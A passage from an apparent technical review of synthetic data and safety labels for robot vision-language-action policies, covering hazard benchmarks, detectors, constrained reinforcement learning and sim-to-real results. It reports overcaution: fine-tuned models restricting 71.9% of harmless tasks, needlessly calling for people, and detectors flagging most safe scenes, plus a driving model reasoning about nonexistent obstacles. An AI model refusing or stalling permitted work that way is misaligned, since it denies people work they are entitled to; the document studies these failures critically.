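ORION reacted to the presence of certain words, not their meaning. With Alpamayo 1.5, text about a car ahead shortened the predicted path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the text about a car ahead had left the vehicle 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. These effects are probably upper bounds, because CARLA's images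 differ from the real roads the models were trained on, which may make the models rely more on the text.

Text that controls the action may still not match the scene. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score whether each reasoning step fits the observations and follows from the previous step. They then used the score as a reward to train a policy. On a synthetic test set, this policy was 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in the scene as a leading existing policy.

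On a suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 generated reasoning about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time.

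## Safety annotations

The mug episode's safety annotation requires the gripper to stay at least 10 cm from the glass beside its path. A simulator can measure this distance at every step, but somebody has to decide that the glass matters and that 10 cm is far enough. Safety labels combine measurement and judgement, and some need much more judgement than others.

### What a safety label can record

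| Kind of label | Example from the mug episode |
|---|---|
| Physical event | the gripper hits the glass at step 165 with a force of 4 newtons |
| Forbidden region or limit | the gripper must stay 10 cm from the glass |
| Hazard in the scene | a glass stands beside the route to the sink |
| Risky step in a plan | carrying the mug, from step 120, is risky while the glass is there |
| Right response | move the glass aside first, then carry the mug |

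A robot can break a limit without causing harm. In one public dataset of a simulated arm picking up cubes, a "danger" label marks entry into a no-go sphere in the simulator and, according to the documentation, doesn't measure the risk of injury. If the sphere's radius is 10 cm, a gripper moving slowly 9.9 cm from the centre would get the label, while one moving fast at 10.1 cm would not.

Whether an object is a hazard depends on what the robot is about to do. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe a power strip below a potted plant. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe, so they label pairs of a scene and an action.

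Risk can also build up over several steps. In an example from *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe if judged from a picture taken before the robot starts, when the burner is still off.

Labels for the right response need the most judgement. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark from November 2026, distinguish six responses, which the mug task can illustrate:

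| Response | Situation |
|---|---|
| Proceed | the counter is clear |
| Refuse | the instruction is to throw the mug at someone |
| Clarify | there are two mugs on the counter |
| Constrain | a glass stands beside the path, so the gripper keeps its distance |
| Recover | the mug slips but lands upright, and the robot can grasp it again |
| Escalate | the mug breaks, and a person has to clear up the pieces |

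A program can check some of these labels if they take the form of conditions. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots that plan with language models, defines three:

- A factual constraint, $\phi(s_t)=1$ for every step $t$, requires a condition $\phi$ to hold in every state $s_t$. For example, the gripper is always at least 10 cm from the glass.
- A causal constraint, $t_p < t_q$, puts action $p$ before action $q$. The robot moves the glass before it carries the mug.
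- A temporal constraint, $t_1 \le t_a \le t_2$, sets a time window for action $a$. The robot turns off the tap within two steps of turning it on.

### Reading labels off a simulator

A simulator already tracks positions and contacts, so a program can label any number of episodes at almost no extra cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a project at Peking University, build many of their labels from three conditions, which amounts to the product

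$$\phi(s,a)=P_s(s)\cdot P_a(a)\cdot R(s,a)$$

Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so $\phi$ is 1 only when the robot does something unsafe (the reverse of SafeMind's convention). $P_s$ is a condition on the state, $P_a$ is a condition on the action, and $R$ is the relation that makes them dangerous together. In the mug episode, $P_s$ could be that a glass stands on the counter, $P_a$ that the arm is moving, and $R$ that the movement brings the gripper within 10 cm of the glass.

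Zhang and colleagues' list of hazards includes collisions with an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. A program can detect these collisions only if it checks what was in view at previous steps. The other hazards on the list are tight corners, collections of fragile objects, precariously placed objects such as a knife on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

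Labels computed from a simulator's exact state can still be wrong. For example, a label for excess force will be wrong if the simulated glass is too light or the contact too soft.

Simulators can also create the hazards. In *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 136 places in simulated homes where an object could become dangerous and listed the relevant properties of 367 objects. A program then combined these places and objects, for instance by putting paper near a stove, to produce 3,042 candidates. A vision-language model checked whether each hazard was visible and convincing, and kept only 580.

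A person audited 116 of the 580 and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.6% (at 95% confidence). The audit covered only hazards the model had kept. If the model rejected real hazards because they were hard to see, the benchmark would be easier than a real home.

Labels read from the simulator can also give a demonstrator knowledge that the robot won't have. Yao and colleagues wanted to train a model to explore a home and report hazards. Their demonstrator knew where every hazard was and went straight to each one, like the ToyBlocks demonstrator that could pick the right block without seeing its letter. Yao and colleagues therefore found the earliest frame in which each hazard was visible and rewrote the demonstration's reasoning text. Before that frame, the text describes exploring an unchecked area, and afterwards it describes approaching a suspected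 hazard.

Training on the rewritten data raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which reflects both missed hazards and false reports, from 18.7% to 45.3%. The best commercial model scored 34.7%, and a person scored 98.0% on a sample of the tasks.

### Adding a risky step to an existing episode

Labels can also go into episodes that somebody has already made. Choi and colleagues started from plans in IS-Bench, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. They marked one step in each plan as risky and added steps that remove the hazard. In one plan, the robot has to clean a sink with a blender in it:

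| Step | Original plan | Plan with safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | put the blender on the countertop | soak the sponge in soap |
| 2 | soak the sponge in soap | wipe the sink (**risky**: electric blender in the sink) |
| 3 | wipe the sink | put the blender on the countertop (**mitigation**) |
| 4 | | wipe the sink |

The original plan was already safe. The new version delays moving the blender to create a risky step to label. Step 2 is an action the robot proposes but should not carry out. A policy that imitated all four steps as an ordinary demonstration would learn to wipe around the blender before moving it.

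These plans are easy to edit because they consist of named actions. Adding "move the glass aside" to the mug episode would take more work, because someone would have to generate new joint targets and render the glass in its new place in every later frame.

To create training data, Choi and colleagues wrote 2,400 risky scenarios, partly with GPT-5.1, and varied them by changing one part at a time. For example, if the scenario was watering a plant near a power strip, they might change the action to moving the strip, or remove the strip from the scene. They then used an image generator to draw the scenes. The resulting 15,100 image-action pairs are almost evenly split between risky and safe, so a model can't do well just by treating every power strip as dangerous.

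### Labels written by language models

SafeMind uses language models for most of the writing, including each example's instruction, scene description and expected safe action. A program checks that the robot has the skills for the task, and people remove poor examples. An image generator then draws the remaining scenes, and people review them again. The benchmark has 5,558 examples, including one with an instruction to turn on a microwave with a cat inside.

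The PlanGuard dataset is larger, with 13,692 training plans, so its labels come from a majority vote of three different models that judge each plan as safe or unsafe. If each model were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, but voting doesn't help when all three overlook the same hazard.

Three experts relabelled a random 1% of the training plans without seeing the models' answers, and the models' majority vote matched the experts' labels on 96.0% of them. If that rate holds for the whole training set, about 550 plans have the wrong label. As a hint, the models received the safety precaution written when the task was created, which helps them notice intended hazards but may be less useful for hazards that a planner introduces by accident. Experts reviewed every label for the 1,992 test plans.

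### How well the labels survive an audit

The most detailed check of safety annotations comes from EmbodiSafety. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and drafted the labels, a video model generated the scenes, and GPT-5.6 removed examples that the images didn't support. Human experts and GPT-6 Astra then separately judged the remaining 1,697 annotations. They agreed that 1,545 were correct, agreed in rejecting 26, and disagreed about the other 126.

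The experts re-examined the 152 disputed annotations, keeping 16, revising 71 and removing 65. The revised and removed annotations made up 8% of the whole set. One revised annotation had originally described a blue flame under a hot pan, although the pan hid the place where the flame would have been. The decision about the pan was right, but a model trained on the original explanation would have learned to report things it couldn't see.

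Three other experts then labelled 320 examples from scratch. Their majority vote matched the benchmark's response for 94.0% of single images and 91.7% of image sequences. They accepted more than one response as appropriate in about a tenth of the cases, most often where the label was clarify, constrain or recover. Giving these cases a single label makes the label look more certain than it is.

Even when a safety label is correct, a model may be able to guess it from the text alone. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 32.3% of the single-image tasks completely correctly without the image, compared with 50.3% with it. A model trained on such examples may learn to associate certain words with danger instead of looking for hazards in the image.

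### Detectors

The simplest use of safety labels is to train a separate model that checks actions before the robot carries them out. EMBGuard checks one action at a time, while PlanGuard checks a whole plan. Neither requires retraining the policy.

False alarms are a serious problem for detectors. When Choi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on safe scenes, it flagged 83.3% of them as risky. On the step-by-step plans, it caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. The larger, 4-billion-parameter version of EMBGuard raised no warning on 61.5% of the safe steps, compared with 42.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71.0% for GPT-5.1.

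Detectors trained on generated images also do worse on real ones. The larger EMBGuard model correctly classified 71.2% of generated test cases as risky or safe, but only 54.3% of real photographs. Since 179 of the 329 photographs show risky cases, always answering "risky" would score 54.4%. The best model Choi and colleagues tested scored 58.4% on the photographs, while people scored 85.6% on a sample of them.

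PlanGuard's 2-billion-parameter version correctly classified 87.15% of the plans in a test set that was half safe and half unsafe. In most homes, far fewer than half of all plans would be unsafe. If 10 plans in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rate were the same for both kinds, the detector would catch about 9 of them and also stop about 127 safe ones.

A detector is more useful when it explains the hazard correctly. A planning model chose the annotated remedy 90.4% of the time when it received the right hazard and the right type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong.

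A VLA outputs joint targets, so a detector that works on named actions can't easily supervise it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also leave collisions out of their categories because they consider collision avoidance the policy's job. For example, a detector checking "carry the mug to the sink" can detect a glass nearby but can't determine whether the next 30 joint targets will make the robot hit it.

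### Filters on training episodes

Developers can also use safety labels to choose which episodes a policy learns from. MimicGen can keep an episode in which the arm knocks over a glass, but a filter that checked the arm's distance to the glass would drop it.

The same filter would drop an episode in which the gripper drifted to 8 cm from the glass and then moved away, so the policy would lose an example of correcting the mistake. It is better to leave the approach out of the imitation loss and keep the correction, because moving away is the right action at 8 cm.

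Filtering can also change the mix of scenes in the data. Suppose half of the episodes with a glass exceed the limit and no others do. Dropping every violation would halve the number of episodes with a glass, so the policy would have fewer examples to learn from in the situation the label was meant to cover.

HomeSafeBench's filter selects hazard scenes, not robot episodes, so its results don't show how much filtering would improve a policy.

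### Constrained learning

In reinforcement learning, a safety label can become a cost $c_t$ that the policy has to keep low while it earns the reward $r_t$ for completing the task. The constrained objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable expected cost and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Writing $J_r$ for the expected reward and $J_c$ for the expected cost, the Lagrangian form moves the limit into the objective:

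$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. Training raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy stays under. For example, suppose the arm can take a short route past the glass or a longer one around it, with a limit of $d=0.10$ violations per episode:

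| Route | Success | Violations per episode | Objective, λ = 0 | Objective, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Long | 85% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The short route scores higher when violations carry no penalty, but a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ makes the long route score higher, and training shifts the policy towards it. Because the long route stays under the limit, $\lambda$ then starts to fall, and the short route can score higher again. Training can therefore alternate between the two routes.

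The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy that took the short route in one episode out of seven would average exactly 0.10 violations per episode and satisfy the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a simulated mobile robot with an arm. They drew on 150,000 indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects to expose the policy to as many hazards as possible. Every step that breaks a rule costs 1. A violation that takes several steps to establish, such as hitting an obstacle that has gone out of view, also costs 1, charged at the last step. They compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement-learning method without explicit safety limits:

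| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA's main result is an 83.58% reduction in cost, which matches the drop in the total over the three tasks. Success also rose by about three percentage points on average, so the robot didn't become safer by giving up on its tasks. On the hardest task, though, the cost is still 8.1, which means many violations. The cost is also a poor measure of how serious they are. A robot that scrapes along a wall for eight steps can incur a higher cost than one that knocks a knife off a counter. All of these results come from simulation.

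Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise SafeVLA's constraint for holding only on average. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\;\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and $V(s)$ is the lowest margin along the safest possible continuation from $s$. A gripper that is 12 cm from a glass but moving towards it too fast to stop in time has a positive margin and a negative $V$. During training, the policy learns only from the task reward where the estimated $V$ is comfortably positive, and learns only to regain safety elsewhere, so it doesn't have to constantly trade reward against safety.

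The method needs a margin for every frame, which Tayal and Nambi get from a vision-language model that scores each image on several questions. For a wheeled robot, these include how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5) and whether the robot is heading towards one (weight 4). If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and the rest are zero, the total is 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 out of a possible 19. A simple statistical model then learns which totals are unsafe from one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The labels are rough at this stage because if the robot bumps into a chair only near the end of an episode, the harmless frames before it also count as unsafe.

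Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 points higher, averaged over five environments. They still describe safety as something they measure, since both the margin and $V$ are estimates.

Another approach enforces the limit while the robot is running. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone leaves safety dependent on the model's uncertain outputs, and adds an explicit constraint layer without retraining the policy. Such a layer could correct a movement that would bring the gripper within 10 cm of the glass, as long as the robot has located the glass.

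### Whether to generate unsafe episodes

Training only on safe episodes limits what a policy can learn. If every demonstration passes a glass at 12 cm, the data don't show whether 8 cm would be dangerous or whether the demonstrator noticed the glass. They also don't show how to move away from a glass the robot has almost touched. And if the robot carries out every instruction in the dataset, the policy has no example of refusing one or asking a question.

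Generated episodes can supply dangerous events, which Cui and colleagues point out are rare in recorded robot data and often unsafe to stage. Reinforcement learning without a model of the environment has to discover these events by trial and error, which *SafeDojo* (2026) identifies as a weakness. SafeDojo trains a VLA with safety costs predicted by a video world model, so the policy can make its mistakes in generated video. Two generated scenes can also be identical except for one object, such as a glass, which makes it clearer what caused the danger.

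The main risk of leaving unsafe episodes unlabelled is that the policy will imitate them, because the imitation loss treats every recorded action as correct. An episode of an arm hitting a glass, for example, trains the policy to hit glasses. A synthetic episode may also show the wrong outcome. If a video model generates a glass that stays upright after a hard knock, the policy learns that hard knocks are harmless.

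Training on unsafe examples can also make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two small vision-language models on 40,000 generated examples. On image sequences, the 4-billion-parameter model's share of completely correct decisions rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it no longer approved any harmful instruction. But it also restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 47.4%. When the robot could have recovered by itself, the model called for a person 55.6% of the time, up from 7.1%. The smaller model also restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 10.5%.

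These models choose responses and don't control motors, so the figures may not carry over to a VLA. Still, the figures suggest that a dataset needs plenty of safe examples that look dangerous. For the mug task, that would include episodes in which a glass stands on the counter well clear of the path and the robot carries on.

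## Results on real robots, with synthetic data alone and mixed with real data

What a real-robot result shows about synthetic data depends on how the policy was trained. If the policy trains only on synthetic episodes, its success rate shows how far they can replace real recordings. If it trains on synthetic episodes first and then on real demonstrations of the task, the result shows whether synthetic data is good preparation. If it trains on both at once, the result shows how much the synthetic data adds.

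### Synthetic episodes alone

The strictest test is zero-shot transfer, in which a policy runs on a real robot without training on any real-robot data for the task. Ai2 tested this with MolmoBot, a VLA built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. It trained on about 4,840 hours of simulated episodes, the part of MolmoBot-Data that uses the Franka arm. *MolmoB0T* reports 120 trials for each policy, with ten pick-and-place tasks in each of four rooms and three attempts at each task. A typical instruction was "put the mug in the brown bowl". An attempt failed if it took longer than a minute or the arm did something unsafe, such as hitting an object at high speed.

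Ai2 compared MolmoBot with π0.5 and its predecessor π0. Physical Intelligence trained both on more than 10,000 hours of real data, and both versions in the test had further training on DROID, a public set of teleoperated Franka episodes. Ai2 also trained MolmoBot-Pi0, which has the same architecture as π0 but learned only from Ai2's simulated episodes. The room columns show successes out of 30:

| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | All trials |
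|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | simulated | 21 | 27 | 26 | 21 | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | simulated | 16 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | real | 19 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 39.2% |
| π0 | real | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9.2% |

The gap between MolmoBot's 79.2% and π0.5's 39.2% is too large to be chance. The difference between simulated and real training data may not explain all of it, because the models also have different architectures. MolmoBot also sees one earlier camera frame, from about half a second before. A version without that frame scored 72.5%, though some of that difference may come from the extra training that the version with the frame received.

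MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0 make a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture, and the gap is still large, at 46.7% against 9.2%. But their training data differs in more than whether it was simulated. Every Franka episode in MolmoBot-Data shows picking or placing, which is what the trials tested, while π0 learned from a mixture of robots and tasks. The training methods also differed, because Ai2 froze the part of the network that processes images.

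The camera position matters too. DROID's outside cameras mostly look over the robot's left or right shoulder, whereas Ai2's simulated cameras could be on any side of the workspace. In the kitchen, the only room with a DROID-style camera, MolmoBot beat π0.5 by only 21 successes to 19 out of 30. In the other three rooms combined, it won by 74 to 28 out of 90. *MolmoB0T* describes its policies as comfortably ahead even with a camera position that favoured the baselines, but a two-trial difference in the kitchen is well within chance, and MolmoBot-Pi0 did worse than π0.5 there. The rooms also differed in other ways (the bedroom tasks took place on a bed), so the camera may not explain the whole gap.

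The benefit is still real, because moving a simulated camera takes almost no effort and a policy that tolerates a badly placed camera is easier to install. But a laboratory that can copy DROID's camera position should expect a much smaller advantage than the headline figures.

Ai2 also trained picking policies on smaller datasets and tested them on the real arm. Increasing the number of object categories from 10 to 100 improved success in simulation, but success on the real arm soon stopped rising. Ai2 suspects that a few categories contain enough different shapes for picking. In a separate comparison, policies that output absolute joint positions did much better on the real arm than policies that output changes in position, although both did about equally well in simulation.

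Opening doors was much harder. Ai2 trained a specialist policy for a two-armed mobile robot and tried it three times on each of three real doors. The robot grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two, both times the same door. The other two doors had their handles on the right, which was less common in the training data. Hardware faults interrupted five trials, so the result is weak evidence of how good the policy is. In simulation, the same policy opened 77.7% of doors.

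### The same synthetic grasps, different models

Ai2's cleanest comparison keeps the architecture fixed and changes the data. Deng and colleagues did the reverse with GraspVLA, training every model they compared on their synthetic grasping dataset, SynGrasp-1B. They tested each one on a real Franka arm under normal conditions, and again with changed lighting, new tablecloths, extra objects or a surface 10 cm higher. A trial succeeded if the arm grasped the right object within three attempts. These are averages over the five conditions, with 150 trials for each figure:

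| Model | Object categories in the synthetic data | Categories only in internet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| π0 without its real-robot pre-training | 80.0% | 37.3% |
| π0 with its real-robot pre-training | 61.3% | 30.7% |
| OpenVLA, an older VLA | 12.7% | 6.0% |

Models trained on the same billion frames had success rates from 12.7% to 93.3% on familiar categories, so the way a model uses synthetic data can matter as much as the data. GraspVLA first predicts a box around the target object, then a grasp pose, then the actions. In a smaller test, with 30 trials per figure, success on familiar categories was 66.6% without these intermediate steps, 80.0% with boxes, and 93.3% with boxes and grasp poses. On categories from internet pictures, the corresponding rates were 53.3%, 76.7% and 93.3%.

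GraspVLA was trained on entirely synthetic actions, but on both rendered and real images. It learned to draw bounding boxes around objects partly from labelled internet pictures, which is how it could find objects that SynGrasp-1B doesn't contain, such as a charger or swimming goggles. The result supports combining synthetic actions with real images, but doesn't show that rendered images alone would be enough.

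π0 also did better when Deng and colleagues left out its real-robot pre-training. They suggest that pre-training on many different robots may not suit this task and arm.

Deng and colleagues also compared GraspVLA with AnyGrasp, a conventional system that finds grasps from depth measurements. When the robot was free to grasp any object, AnyGrasp succeeded in 100% of trials with common objects and GraspVLA in 93.3%. With transparent objects, whose depth is hard to measure, AnyGrasp's success rate fell to 10.0%, while GraspVLA's was 86.6%. GraspVLA is slower, making 5 predictions a second compared with AnyGrasp's 37.

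Grasping is a single skill, though. Tian and colleagues tried zero-shot transfer on a wider selection, starting from a π0 network that they had pre-trained on InternData-A1. For six tasks they trained it further on 500 simulated episodes each, then ran 30 real trials:

| Task | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 87% |
| Close a box | 63% |
| Sweep up rubbish | 60% |
| Pass an object from one arm to the other | 57% |
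| Make a sandwich | 50% |
| Pack objects into a box | 50% |

With four further tasks included, the average success rate was above 50%. These figures are respectable for policies that had never trained on recordings from a real robot, but a policy that fails in half of its attempts to make a sandwich is still too unreliable for use in a kitchen. Tian and colleagues selected the ten tasks from the 70 in their dataset, so the average may not hold for the other 60.

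### Synthetic pre-training followed by real demonstrations

A less demanding approach is to simulate only the large, general dataset from which a VLA first learns to move, then fine-tune the model on real demonstrations of each task.

To test this, Tian and colleagues trained a network with π0's architecture on InternData-A1 alone. It began with the weights of PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0, and trained for about as many steps as the official π0. They then gave both models the same further training for each task. On 49 two-armed tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the results were:

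| Pre-training | Tidy scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond PaliGemma | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Physical Intelligence's real data | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| InternData-A1 | 60.0% | 26.5% |

The gains over the official π0 are therefore 5.0 and 6.5 points. (The text of the paper's first version gives 6 and 5, which doesn't match its table.) In the abstract published at the CVPR conference in June 2026, Tian and colleagues claim only that the model "matches" π0. That seems the better description, because pre-training in simulation may give a model an advantage on a simulated test.

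Real robots provide a fairer test. Tian and colleagues used five ordinary tasks, such as heating a sandwich and putting a marker in a pen holder, and four harder ones: folding clothes, sorting small industrial parts, unscrewing a bottle cap and zipping a bag. Each model had 30 trials per task. The model pre-trained on synthetic data scored 6.2 points higher on average on the ordinary tasks and had comparable results on the harder ones. With 150 trials per model on the ordinary tasks, the 6.2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of nearly 6 points, so "comparable" is a fair summary for both groups of tasks.

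Parity is still notable because InternData-A1 contains almost no bottle caps or zips, and three of the four harder tasks used a robot that neither pre-training set contained. But the experiment compares two whole datasets, not simulated and real versions of the same episodes. Physical Intelligence hasn't released its data, so nobody outside the company can match the two datasets for tasks, robots or hours. Both models were also trained on real demonstrations before the test, so the result doesn't show that a policy can fold clothes without them.

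Tian and colleagues made a second comparison using public datasets, with 500,000 training steps on each:

| Pre-training data | Kind | RoboTwin, tidy | RoboTwin, cluttered | Real: sort rubbish | Real: pass a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | real | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgiBot World | real | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| RoboCasa | simulated | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
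| InternData-A1 | simulated | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

InternData-A1's 90.0% on sorting rubbish may not reflect general preparation, because the dataset already includes 13,439 simulated episodes of that task, 4,579 of them with the robot used in the real trials. Passing a bottle to a person is a better test because the dataset has no direct equivalent. On that task, the result was 60.0% with InternData-A1 and 56.7% with AgiBot World, a difference of one trial in 30.

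RoboCasa's results also show that a dataset's usefulness doesn't depend only on whether it is simulated. RoboCasa nearly equalled AgiBot World in simulation but was far behind on both real tasks. Tian and colleagues attribute InternData-A1's lead over RoboCasa to more realistic images and more data, but they didn't separate the effects of the two.

### What the pre-training set should contain

To find out which episodes helped, Tian and colleagues removed one part of InternData-A1 at a time and repeated a shorter pre-training run. All the scores come from RoboTwin:

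| Part removed | Share of the dataset | Tidy scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| Plain pick-and-place | 30.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Doors, lids, drawers and other jointed objects | 11.7% | 55.5% | 19.5% |
| Other short tasks | 36.0% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Tasks that chain at least three skills | 21.8% | 54.0% | 19.0% |

Plain pick-and-place made up nearly a third of the episodes, yet removing it reduced performance the least. Removing the episodes with jointed objects reduced it more, even though there were far fewer of them. Tian and colleagues hypothesise that variety of movement matters most. A policy trained only on pick-and-place sees few of the movements an arm can make, whereas pushing a distant drawer or lifting a lid puts the arm's joints in unusual positions.

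MolmoBot did well after training mostly on picking and placing, which seems to contradict this, but Ai2 also tested it on picking and placing. A narrow dataset can be enough for the tasks it covers and still prepare a model poorly for others, such as folding clothes.

Pre-training on synthetic data can also reduce the number of real demonstrations a new task requires. Deng and colleagues adapted GraspVLA to three tasks that its synthetic data didn't cover, with ten real trials per task. One was to pick up a mug without touching the inside. Before adaptation, GraspVLA grasped the mug in 80% of trials, but never without touching the inside. After 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for π0 and 10% for the same network without synthetic pre-training. In the second task, taking bottles from a tightly packed group in order, the success rates were 90%, 50% and 0%,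 respectively.

The third job involved unusual industrial parts and needed no demonstrated movements. Deng and colleagues supplied only images with boxes drawn around the parts, and success rose from 40% to 90%. GraspVLA could already grasp the parts but often failed to identify the one the instruction referred to. Ten trials per job is a small number, but it is plausible that the model learned to grasp from simulation and needed only a little real data to learn the names and preferences that nobody had put into the simulator.

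### How many simulated episodes replace a real one

If a developer can collect either real or simulated episodes for a task, an exchange rate helps with the choice. Let $S_{\text{real}}(n)$ be the success rate after training on $n$ real episodes and $S_{\text{sim}}(m)$ the rate after training on $m$ simulated ones. The exchange rate is

$$r = \frac{m}{n}\quad\text{where}\quad S_{\text{sim}}(m)=S_{\text{real}}(n)$$

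Tian and colleagues estimated $r$, the number of simulated episodes needed to match one real episode, for four tasks. They fine-tuned their network, already pre-trained on InternData-A1, on either 200 real episodes or between 200 and 1,600 simulated ones, and tested each resulting model in 30 real trials. For sorting rubbish and wiping up a stain, 200 simulated episodes did about as well as 200 real ones, so $r$ is about 1. For flipping a package on a moving conveyor and picking the object named in an instruction, it took about 1,600 simulated episodes to match the 200 real ones, so $r$ is about 8.

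Simulation looks cheap even at eight simulated episodes to one real one, since 1,600 episodes at under $0.003 each cost less than $5 to compute. If each real episode lasted 20 seconds, like the mug episode, 200 of them would be 67 minutes of data, which would take more than three hours of teleoperation at Ai2's assumed 20 usable minutes per hour. But writing the skill and preparing the objects for simulation could easily take longer. Simulation is therefore most worthwhile when the same skills and objects serve many tasks.

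These rates are for a network that had already been trained on simulated versions of at least some of these tasks, including the 13,439 episodes of sorting rubbish and 4,806 of flipping packages. The 200 simulated episodes added to that earlier training, while the 200 real ones were the network's first recordings from a real robot. A network without the same pre-training might need far more simulated episodes.

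Tian and colleagues also matched the simulated camera views and joint commands closely to those of the real robot, but the backgrounds, lighting, textures and table layouts needed only a rough match. With 30 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 70% can easily score anywhere between 54% and 86%, so two policies with similar scores may differ noticeably in true success rate.

The number of simulated episodes that equal one real episode may also change between 200 real episodes and 2,000. Suppose the package's friction is slightly wrong in simulation. More simulated episodes will teach the policy to handle more positions and packages, but they won't correct the friction error. The policy's success rate will then level off, and after that no number of additional simulated episodes will help as much as one more real episode.

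Other ways of generating episodes have much worse exchange rates. DreamGen's results in RoboCasa imply that it takes between 100 and 333 generated episodes to match one simulator episode, and those tests were run in simulation. An exchange rate describes one method, task and starting model, so it is weak evidence about synthetic data in general.

### Training on both at once

In joint training, also called co-training, each training batch contains synthetic and real examples. The usual loss is a weighted average:

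$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ are the imitation losses on synthetic and real data, and the mixing ratio $\alpha$ is the synthetic share. In practice, the training program usually draws a synthetic example with probability $\alpha$ and a real one otherwise, which gives the same loss on average.

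Unless researchers choose $\alpha$ deliberately, the larger dataset dominates. Suppose there are 50 real mug episodes and 5,000 simulated ones. If the program draws every episode equally often, about 1% of the examples are real, and the policy mostly learns how simulated mugs behave. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes the program draw each real episode 100 times as often as each simulated one, but the policy may then start to memorise the 50 real episodes.

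The ratio also affects the actions when simulated and real physics disagree. Say the robot has to push the mug 4 cm across the counter. The simulated mug slides 0.8 cm for each centimetre of push, so the demonstrated push is 5 cm. The real mug slides only 0.5 cm, so a person pushes 8 cm. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of image apart, a network that predicts one action under squared error learns the weighted average:

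$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{syn}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{real}}$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 shortens the push from 6.5 cm to 5.3 cm, so the real mug moves 2.65 cm instead of 3.25 cm. If the policy can tell simulated images from real ones, it can learn a 5 cm push for simulated images and an 8 cm push for real ones, while still using both to learn where the mug is.

This may explain why Wei and colleagues, working with Russ Tedrake's laboratory, found in a controlled 2025 study that some visual difference between simulation and reality helped joint training. They studied a single task, pushing an object across a flat surface using camera images, and the best policies had learned to distinguish simulation from reality. For this task, accurate physics could matter more than realistic pictures. GR00T N1 builds in a similar distinction by treating generated and real episodes as coming from different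 robots.

Wei and colleagues also found that simulated data helped most when real data was scarce. Adding simulated episodes improved the policy up to a point, after which success levelled off. With more real episodes, it levelled off at a higher rate. In another 2025 study, Maddukuri and colleagues tested joint training on a robot arm and a humanoid. They reported that simulated data improved performance on real tasks by 38% on average, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

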